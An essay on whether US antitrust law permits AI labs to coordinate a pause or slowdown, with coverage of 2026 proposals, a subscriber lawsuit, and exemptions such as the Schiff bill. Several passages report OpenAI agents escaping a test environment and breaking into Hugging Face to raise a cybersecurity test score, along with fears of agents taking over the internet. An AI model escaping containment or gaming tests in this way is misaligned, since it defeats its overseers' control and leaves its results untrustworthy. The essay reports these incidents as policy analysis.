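Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022) that people worried about advanced AI had been too quick to dismiss building it more slowly. She answered the common objection that this would take an almost impossible degree of worldwide coordination by citing technologies that people had held back even though somebody stood to gain from them, such as human cloning and geoengineering. Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves, as in 1974, when leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar drew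 up safety rules the following year.

Grace also questioned whether AI development was an arms race. A country with more missiles than its enemy has an advantage, but nobody gains by being first to build an AI that is likely to kill everyone, including its owner. A developer's decision to race then depends on how likely it thinks a disaster is and how much safer it thinks its own system would be than a rival's. Felstead warns that labs will all keep going if each thinks it is the careful one.

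Her examples are good evidence that people can forgo a profitable technology, but weaker evidence that competing companies can do so by themselves, because in many of them people held back due to law or professional ethics. The biologists who called a halt in 1974 were mainly academics with no product to delay, so their halt did not raise the questions that one by companies with paying customers would.

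In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a different explanation, that the idea made little sense in 2023 because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, he argues, models had become informative enough that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, developers should wait until AI is dangerous enough to be worth studying, which leaves them less time to organise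 a slowdown.

### A pause that begins with a failed test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), proposed a narrower scheme than the six-month halt. It would begin only when somebody found a specific danger, and it has five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses some of its work.
3. Other developers hear of the failure and pause related work too.
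4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose a new model gives a student usable instructions for making a dangerous virus. Its developer stops training it. A second developer, training a similar model, also stops, while a third keeps training an image generator that could not do the same harm. Two months later, researchers find that removing certain biology papers from the training data solves the problem. The first two developers make the change, repeat the tests and resume training.

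The third step protects a developer that looks for dangers and reports them. Without it, that developer would fall behind rivals that had not looked. But the second developer has to stop even though its own model has not failed anything. The step could also tempt a company that has fallen behind to raise a false alarm, if the alarm would stop a leader's project but not its own.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a developer keep to the pause. The legal ratings below follow Felstead's analysis of American law.

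| Version | What holds a developer to the pause | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Pausing agreement | A promise to the other developers | High, because it limits output | Courts may refuse to enforce it |
| Common auditor | A contract with an auditor who tests everyone's models | Lower, but still serious | One developer's failure stops another's work |
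| Legal requirement | A law that orders tests and pauses | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | It needs a legislature to act |

Alaga and Schuett concluded that coordinated pausing was promising, but they singled out antitrust law as an obstacle that developers would have to overcome.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but that AI was already speeding up AI research.

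Anthropic wrote that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a way to verify that other leading developers had done the same. This was not a promise, and no such way to verify existed. Anthropic wanted several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They would also need rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thought pausing alone would achieve little, because doing so "would change who the front-runner is".

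Any company may make such a statement on its own. But a conditional statement is also an offer that rivals can accept. If Google had replied that it would stop on the same terms, the two companies would have come close to exchanging promises.

### What makes a pause credible also makes it risky

Felstead responded later that month in Lawfare. A court that saw a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output would probably hold it per se illegal. Developers could reduce this risk with a looser arrangement, but they would then have less reason to rely on each other. A firm commitment, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating would help the pause last, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

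If a court agreed to apply the rule of reason instead, the developers would still need a justification the court could accept. They could not simply argue that racing is dangerous, since the Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument from the engineers in 1978. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by a failed evaluation. The developers could then defend the pause as part of a common safety test that helps customers compare products.

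This justification is strongest for the model that failed. It is weaker for the second developer in the virus example, whose customers would lose a product that had not failed any test. It would hardly support a general limit on the speed of progress, which would apply to safe and dangerous models alike.

A narrow design would therefore help. The pause could depend on a published test rather than a date, cover only the dangerous capability, and end when the model passes. Felstead considers separate contracts with a common auditor more defensible than a direct agreement. If the auditor reported only whether a model had failed, rivals would not learn each other's plans. Even so, each developer would presumably sign because it expected the others to sign, and a court could treat that shared understanding as an agreement despite the separate contracts. Even a company that expected to win in court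 might decide against a pause because it wanted to avoid years of litigation.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training without an agreement with anyone. Altman said the incident had forced the pause, Axios reported.

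A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now.

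The signatories also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the statement. Seven weeks later, the statement became evidence in a lawsuit.

### Four chief figures agree in public

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

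His word for the remedy was "pacing", which he distinguished from halting training or technical progress. It would give companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. The plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
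- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second and third steps are connected because he thought democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over authoritarian countries, mainly China. If that lead were nine months, a one-year delay would leave American companies three months behind, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

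*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, replied within an hour, writing "Dario is right". Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct." *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

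That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that would favour them. Within a week, subscribers sued the companies, alleging that they had agreed to slow down.

### The subscribers' complaint

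Four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the Northern District of California on 18 September. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and say that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, and they do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. They want triple damages, a jury trial and an injunction.

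The subscribers also cite the companies' own caution about the law as evidence. Amodei had written that certain conversations would require a waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The subscribers argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

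The companies did not immediately respond when Huamani asked for comment the day after the filing. By early December, no answer in court, motion to dismiss or ruling had been widely reported.

### From an agreement to a law

On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord did not amount to a government-backed slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

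In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, let others test and audit them, and give evaluators a place inside the company. Speed limits would stop AI from completely taking over its own development. One option is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Further rules would govern how fast the leading companies progress. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic had said in June that having the option to pause would be good for the world.

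Under competition law, whether developers pause or only slow down matters much less than who imposes the limit. Rivals can restrict output by agreeing to produce less as well as by agreeing to produce nothing, but a developer that obeys a statute is not conspiring with others that obey it. Amodei describes the steps Anthropic had already taken as "voluntary and unilateral", which would also place them outside Section 1.

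### When public agreement becomes a legal agreement

Suppose four developers each delay their next model by three months. If each delays because of an alarming result in its own tests, they have merely acted in parallel, which is lawful even if each watches what the others do. If each delays because the others have promised to, they have an agreement. An outsider would see the same delays either way, so American courts look for further evidence of what the Supreme Court called "a conscious commitment to a common scheme" in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984).

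One recognised kind of evidence of an agreement is conduct that would have hurt a company if its rivals had not done the same. According to the race argument, slowing down alone would hurt a developer in this way. When the developers' employees wrote that competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing alone, they gave the subscribers a reason to infer an agreement if several labs then slowed together.

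The subscribers could also rely on *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A manager of cinemas in Texas sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. He demanded that they set a minimum ticket price for later showings of their best films and keep those films out of double bills. The distributors largely complied. No direct evidence showed that they had discussed the plan with each other, but the Supreme Court held that it was enough that each joined knowing the others had been asked to. An essay that invites all the leading labs to slow down, followed by approving replies on the same day, has some of the same features.

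The comparison is weakest on what the companies agreed to do. The cinema manager named a price, and the distributors changed their contracts. Amodei specified no rate of progress, release date or model in the plan that the others endorsed, and Hassabis said that the details still needed work. Four executives can all believe that the industry should slow down without any of them committing to do so. Amodei had also said that the most difficult coordination would need government support, so his request for a waiver fits a company that was holding back from coordinating at least as well as one that was already conspiring.

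Some of the statements may also have legal protection. Antitrust law lets competitors jointly ask the government for new rules, and both the July letter and much of Amodei's essay asked for such rules. The subscribers say they do not object to these requests. They may still cite the requests as background, but they need additional evidence to prove a private agreement.

Lehane's remark is potentially more serious than any of the public endorsements, because it indicates private contact among three of the four companies. If they discussed only how to test models, the contact would resemble the joint safety research that the law often allows, but the subscribers would have a much stronger case if the companies discussed how fast to train models or when to release them. The subscribers would probably learn what was discussed only if the judge let the case proceed far enough for them to demand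 internal documents. They have little evidence against SpaceXAI, which was not one of the three, beyond Musk's approval of the essay.

An offer can cause legal trouble even if nobody accepts it. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a call how his company would behave if its only rival helped to end a price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. The case shows that speaking in public is not a defence in itself, although the FTC relied on a different statute, which private plaintiffs cannot use, and the message was far more specific than Amodei's essay.

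European law would be stricter, because it also prohibits concerted practices, which require less than an agreement. The container lines got into legal trouble by publicly announcing price increases, although they gave figures and dates, which the four AI executives did not. An American waiver would not settle the matter in Europe, and Constantin notes that the companies have no one there to ask for one.

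### What subscribers could have lost

Private plaintiffs seeking damages must show that the violation cost them money or property, while those seeking an injunction need only show the threat of such a loss. The subscribers sued six days after the essay appeared, too soon for any agreement made that day to have delayed much. They mainly claim that they will pay for services that improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

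Such a loss is real in principle. Suppose an agreement delays a better model from January to April, and the model would have been worth an extra $5 a month to a subscriber at the same price. The subscriber loses $15, which becomes $45 when damages are tripled. For ten million such subscribers, damages would total $450 million. Customers could not easily avoid the loss by switching, because the other leading services would be slowing down too.

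But the plaintiffs would have to show that the model would have arrived in January without the agreement, and the companies had several other reasons for delay in 2026. Nolan reports that the US government had Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks under export controls and forced OpenAI to postpone the full release of another. OpenAI stopped training after the July break-in. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. A court would have to separate the effect of any agreement from these other causes. It would also have to consider that the delay might affect users differently, since a programmer might value the better model highly while someone who uses it for recipes might not notice the improvement.

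Subscribers would benefit from the delay if it made an accident less likely. Under the rule of reason, however, the developers would have to connect that benefit to competition, for example by showing that a safer product attracted more customers.

Limiting every company's pace could also cause a more ordinary harm by preserving the leader's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed the slowdown. He wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A race theorist would see this as what allows companies to be cautious, but to an antitrust lawyer it could sound like a promise that no company will lose customers to a faster rival. Both descriptions can be true of the same arrangement,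 and the sincerity of its proposers does not determine which effect is larger.

### Slowing down alone

The subscribers accept that any developer may slow down on its own, but they oppose an agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", a phrase Huamani quotes from their complaint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The two sides therefore share much of this fear of AI but disagree about whether companies can act on it separately.

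OpenAI's two pauses show that a company can pause without an agreement with its competitors. But both followed OpenAI's own security failures, when continuing might have had its own disadvantages. Neither involved giving up months of progress because of a danger the whole industry faced.

The race models suggest that it helps when one developer slows down unilaterally, but only to a limited extent. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company with a small, publicly known lead can take few precautions without risking that lead. In Gan's simulation, when one lab slowed down, its rivals slowed only partly in response. The subscribers' position would be adequate if one developer had a clear lead, but much less so if several were close together.

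It also depends on whether the developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a company needs only enough confidence that its rival will be careful, and lawful evidence could provide it. If independent evaluators inside each company published what they found, every developer could see that the others were keeping to their own policies and decide separately to do the same. Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, which OpenAI said it would match, could work this way. In a prisoner's dilemma, better information is not enough if the companies play only once.

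Repeated encounters could change that, as could penalties that made recklessness unprofitable. Such penalties are presumably what the subscribers mean by individual accountability. But Askell and colleagues doubted that customers, courts and regulators could yet hold AI developers to account for their risks. If that is still true, telling each company to slow down alone leaves the race largely unchanged. A law that bound all of them would avoid this problem, and the subscribers say they don't object to the companies asking for one.

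## Legal routes to permitted cooperation

Until a legislature orders developers to slow down, they can look for protection in existing rules. American law gives competitors several ways to work together with less legal risk, most of them older than the AI industry. These help a good deal with joint research and testing, but much less with an agreement to delay a model.

### Registering a joint project

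Congress passed what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) in 1984, after supporters argued that the threat of antitrust suits was holding back American technology. The law first covered joint research. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and later to organisations that develop standards.

If two developers sign a contract to design a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge the project by the rule of reason rather than treat it as illegal per se. The developers do not need government approval, but if they notify the Justice Department and the FTC of the project, anyone who successfully sues them over it can collect only the actual loss instead of three times as much.

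Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint work on red-teaming methods and the exchange of technical benchmarks. But the Act guarantees the rule of reason only to companies that are making or carrying out a contract, so that guarantee doesn't cover a researcher who, without a contract, calls a rival about a newly found flaw.

The Act also excludes agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide their products. Two developers could therefore register a project to build a safety test, but not a promise not to release any model that fails it.

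In his November 2025 paper, Felstead proposed amending the Act to let companies restrict output when doing so demonstrably reduces a risk. They would have to agree on the restriction through an open process, limit its duration and allow for its review. A newly discovered vulnerability might justify such a restriction, for example. Courts would no longer condemn a pause automatically, but developers would still have to defend it under the rule of reason. They would then face the same problem as the engineers in 1978, because a court would ask how the pause helped competition.

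### Asking the agencies first

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the Department would sue. In this procedure, called a business review, the Department can reply that it does not intend to sue, reply that it will sue, or decline to say. The FTC gives similar advice in advisory opinions.

Even a favourable answer states only what the Department currently intends, which can change, and it does not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. Both procedures often take months, according to Just Security. That might be acceptable for a permanent arrangement, such as a common auditor, but it would be too slow for developers who had just found a dangerous capability and wanted to stop training that week.

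Felstead wrote in 2025 that no leading lab appeared to have asked for a business review. He suggested that labs might fear an inconclusive answer that drew attention to them, and that the Department could encourage them to apply. The agencies may be willing to listen, since Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

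### Guidelines withdrawn and not replaced

For 24 years, companies could also compare their plans with the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The agencies said they would sometimes apply the rule of reason to a restriction that looked illegal per se, but only if it was reasonably necessary to a joint project that made the companies more efficient.

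The guidelines also described "safety zones", in which the agencies would presume that a collaboration was lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. If there were five comparable AI developers, a joint project between two of them could fall within the second zone, but a project that included all five could not. Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped the leading labs much.

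The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, partly because the guidelines did not cover new technologies such as AI. Melissa Holyoak, an FTC commissioner, objected that the agencies had done so "without providing any replacement guidance", according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group. Andrew Ferguson, who also dissented, has since become the FTC's chair. Felstead took this as a sign in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that the agencies might be open to writing new guidelines that explicitly protect safety research.

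The agencies opened an inquiry on 23 February 2026 and asked for public comments. In a comment dated 21 May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a safe harbour covering AI safety and AI security. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, also called for safe harbours in his comment, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026). He argued that the agencies should ordinarily leave companies alone when they do research together, build infrastructure, develop common safety tests or compare privacy tools. He worried most about useful projects that companies abandon because they are unsure of the law, since these losses go unseen.

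But Abbott would not protect "naked agreements" on output, meaning agreements to produce less without serving a legitimate joint project. A pause tied to a common safety test might not count as one, but a general slowdown probably would. So even sympathetic guidelines might not change the legal position of a general slowdown, which is the hardest case.

The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). By early December there was no report that they had finished. New guidelines would not bind the courts or private plaintiffs.

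### Asking for a law, and obeying one

Competitors may jointly ask the government for rules that would restrict competition. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid railroads from running a publicity campaign, some of it deceptive, for laws that would hurt truckers. Lawyers call this protection Noerr-Pennington immunity, after *Noerr* and a 1965 case, *Pennington*. Companies do not have to apply for it, and it protects them against private plaintiffs as well as the government.

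The immunity protects companies' request to the government, but not an agreement to limit their business until the request is granted. In 1983 a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who were publicly paid to defend poor people, agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their pay, which it did. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the lawyers had been free to lobby for the increase but that their boycott was illegal. Developers who agreed to release no new models until Congress passed a safety law would have the same problem, even if the law was a good one.

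Developers may pause together if a law requires it, but encouragement from officials is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price argued that officials had known about and approved the scheme. The Supreme Court said that tacit approval gave them no immunity. The same reasoning applies to the voluntary arrangements of 2026. According to Just Security, an executive order asks developers to let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before release. If three developers agreed among themselves to allow 60 days, the extra 30 days would be their own agreement to delay release.

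A US state can also replace competition with regulation, but if it leaves the decisions to people in the industry, it must actively supervise them. North Carolina's dental board, for example, had told people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied the board antitrust immunity because most of its members were practising dentists and the state had not supervised it. A state AI safety board run by the leading developers would also need active state supervision to be immune.

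Section 708 of the Defense Production Act also allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies that help provide for the national defence. The companies then have a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under the agreement. Felstead mentions the section as a subject for further research. Section 708 might cover a pause if the president accepted that slowing AI development helped to defend the country, but a president worried about China might not accept this.

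### What eleven national security cases suggest

In the early 1950s, President Truman granted oil companies an exception to antitrust law under the Defense Production Act, although the Justice Department and the FTC opposed it. Iran had nationalised its oil industry, a British boycott had cut off Iranian oil, and the United States needed the companies to work together to supply Europe.

This is part of one of the cases that Cullen O'Keefe collected in 2020 in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* He searched court decisions and earlier scholarship for every American example with substantial evidence that security or foreign policy had influenced antitrust enforcement. He found eleven, dating from 1916 to 2015. For each, he recorded whether both concerns were about the same conduct, whether the government sued or held back, and whether the president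 took part. He also asked whether security and economics called for different decisions and, if so, which prevailed. They conflicted in seven cases:

| Case | The conflict | What prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific, 1943 | Prosecuting railways for price fixing might disrupt the war effort | Security |
| Oil cartel, 1952 | The government needed the companies it accused to keep its allies supplied | Security, mostly |
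| United Fruit, 1953 | A suit might weaken an American company that was in conflict with Guatemala's left-wing government | Security, mostly |
| Uranium cartel, 1972 | Friendly governments supported the cartel | Security, probably |
| AT&T, 1974 | The defence secretary wanted to keep the telephone network whole | Economics |
| Transatlantic air fares, 1984 | Britain objected to an investigation of its airlines | Security |
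| Defence mergers, 2015 | The Pentagon wanted its own power to review mergers | Economics |

O'Keefe concludes that economic considerations have come to matter more over time. They prevailed in none of the four earlier conflicts but in two of the three later ones. He also finds that the president was involved in five of the seven, and that the government rarely sues a company to achieve an unrelated security goal. The one example is its suit against United Fruit, which it postponed while the company was useful against Guatemala's government. It went ahead after a coup, partly to show that the company did not control American policy.

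Three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and O'Keefe warns that his conclusions are uncertain. He also thought the trend might reverse if security regained the importance it had for much of the twentieth century. There is some sign of this. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) says American intelligence agencies urged the Justice Department to support a merger between the technology companies HPE and Juniper, because American firms needed to be large enough to compete with Huawei.

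The case about air fares may be the most useful for AI developers. After Laker Airways, a low-fare British airline, failed, its liquidators accused rival airlines of colluding on prices to ruin it. In 1984 President Reagan ordered the Justice Department to stop its investigation, but the liquidators' lawsuit continued. Likewise, a president who wanted AI companies to cooperate could restrain federal prosecutors, but the subscribers who sued in 2026 could still pursue their case.

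Security could also be a reason to oppose a pause, since many American officials today fear falling behind China in AI more than moving too fast. In most of the conflicts O'Keefe describes, officials wanted companies to keep supplying something. The closest case to a pause came in the late 1950s, when the Eisenhower administration decided that the country relied too heavily on foreign oil and asked companies to limit their imports voluntarily. That raised obvious antitrust problems, and in 1959 the government made the limits mandatory.

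O'Keefe adds that a court would not accept rivalry with China alone as a justification. Companies would have to show how the cooperation affected their customers, who may include the government. The OECD similarly discusses security as a factor that can change the facts of a competition case, rather than as a separate aim of competition law.

### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies once hesitated to warn their competitors about hackers because their lawyers feared an antitrust suit. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". That reassured companies about the two agencies but not about private plaintiffs, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law in December 2015. The act allows companies to exchange information about cyber threats and help each other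 deal with them without registering or asking permission.

If hackers tried to steal models from two developers, the developers could rely on the 2015 Act to compare the network addresses behind the attacks. It is less clear what else they could share. The Competitive Enterprise Institute says that the 2014 statement deals with technical details of this kind and does not adequately cover jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or the deliberate corruption of training data. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers AI safety research, but he would rather have Congress say so. The Act would be poorly suited to a case where a model deceived its own developer and no hacker was involved. Congress also originally set the Act to expire in September 2025, so companies depend on its renewal.

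### The Schiff bill

In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute, an American policy group, drafted an exemption for AI on the model of the cybersecurity law. It covered only information and assistance, and Felstead thought that it had "considerable merit". A bill introduced on 23 July 2026 goes further. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* with one House member from each party. It lists six kinds of risk:

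- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious consequences.
- People lose much of their ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system.
- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that makes one of these outcomes substantially more likely.
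- AI is open to unauthorised access that could lead to any of these outcomes, or that benefits one of the four countries.

Companies could exchange information about these risks and lend each other staff, software or hardware to deal with them. The bill would also allow them to reduce the listed risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI, which would cover a pause. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. But they would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for the pause.

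Two developers who stopped training because a model had given usable instructions for making a virus would fit these terms well. They could send the notice and stop on the same day. A general limit on the pace of AI development would be harder to justify, because the developers would have to connect it to a listed risk, such as AI that improves itself. A delay intended to prevent biased decisions or job losses would not qualify.

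Under the bill, companies that were sued would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. No more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did could serve any other purpose. If a plaintiff found an email in which an executive welcomed a pause because a rival was about to overtake the company, a court would have to decide whether beating the rival was a purpose of the pause or only a side effect. The companies might therefore win only after years of litigation, which is much of what they wanted to avoid.

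Developers might also have trouble checking that their rivals are keeping to an agreement. The bill's information-sharing provision does not permit them to exchange "price or cost information", and computing power is one of their largest costs, so developers who compared their computing use might lose the bill's protection. The provision on pauses has no such exclusion, but it does not mention inspections. An independent auditor would again be the safer choice.

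The attorney general could ask a court to stop a pause if the companies could not prove their purpose, or if the pause was likely to increase the listed risks overall. The government might argue that a long delay would let China take the lead. Others would be unlikely to challenge a pause early, because the notices would be confidential. The bill would not change European law.

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried by mid-September to attach an antitrust exemption for AI to that year's defence bill. By early December there was no report that Congress had passed such an exemption. Even if the Schiff bill had already been law, the four companies that subscribers sued in September could have used it to defend an agreed slowdown only if they had given notice beforehand.

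The routes compare as follows:

| Route | How quickly it applies | Protection against private lawsuits | Could it cover a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCRPA notification | At once | Rule of reason and no triple damages | No |
| Business review or FTC opinion | Often after months | None | Yes, but the agency could change its mind |
| New agency guidelines | When the agencies finish them | None | Unlikely for a general slowdown |
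| Joint requests to government | At once | Yes | Only the request for one |
| Cybersecurity law of 2015 | At once | Yes | No |
| Defense Production Act agreement | After the president approves | A defence in court | Possibly |
| Law requiring a pause | When a legislature passes it | Yes | Yes |
| Schiff bill, if passed | Once companies send a notice | Yes, if they prove their purpose | Yes |

### Whether developers should have an exemption

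In November 2026 the Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts whether developers who slow down together need special protection. Their anonymous answers appear in *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation*. Several experts thought existing law was enough. One accepted that fear of the law might prevent some useful cooperation but saw little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions", since a standards organisation might handle the safety problems. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, because developers had shown that their own incentives would not keep people safe. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

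This argument is persuasive for joint testing. Felstead himself thinks that most safety collaboration would probably survive a challenge, and the NCRPA already removes much of the legal risk. The argument is much less persuasive for a pause, because the NCRPA excludes it and the Supreme Court's decision on the engineers makes it hard to defend.

Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One argued that the agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance as the technology changes, while Congress might write rules that soon become obsolete. The same expert did not want the agencies or the courts to weigh safety against competition, because once they accepted one outside goal as an excuse for restricting competition, other industries would ask them to accept more. However, guidance does not prevent private lawsuits, and the plaintiffs who sued the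 developers in 2026 were private.

That is one reason the article in Just Security calls for an exemption. Its authors helped develop the idea behind the Schiff bill, so they are not neutral. Their best evidence concerns distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. They cite testimony by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by leading AI companies. He said that foreign developers had once been 12 to 18 months behind American ones, and that distillation had helped cut the gap to four to six months. Yet the Forum's members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

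The American companies all want to stop distillation, so if they still do not discuss it, fear of the law is a more likely explanation than reluctance to cooperate. But this example mainly supports the part of the bill about sharing information. The authors also want companies to be able to jointly limit the first release of a new model, because a foreign developer could otherwise copy a similar model from whichever company released first. They have less evidence that antitrust law is what prevents companies from slowing down, and they acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

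Other critics think an exemption would mainly protect the companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks instead. When AI companies asked for a broad exemption to let them slow down together, the Trump administration accused them of trying to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson, who had opposed withdrawing the guidelines, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more regulation and for permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

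A company that asks for both a law and permission to make agreements with its rivals is not necessarily acting in bad faith. If it would fall behind by slowing down alone, it might welcome either one, since both would restrain its rivals. But a law could be better for everyone else, because legislators write it in public and can make it stricter than companies want, whereas companies that agree among themselves choose their own terms. One of the Chamber's experts warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications", and the German carmakers showed how easily companies can use technical cooperation to avoid doing better.

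The Schiff bill only partly answers this criticism. The companies would have to prove that their purpose was safety, but they could start a pause without approval, keep the notice secret and continue for as long as they liked unless somebody took them to court. Congress could require them to publish the notice and to end each pause after 90 days unless the Justice Department agreed to extend it. Developers could still stop at once after a failed test, but they could not make the pause permanent without outside approval.

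## What developers did together, and whether the law held them back

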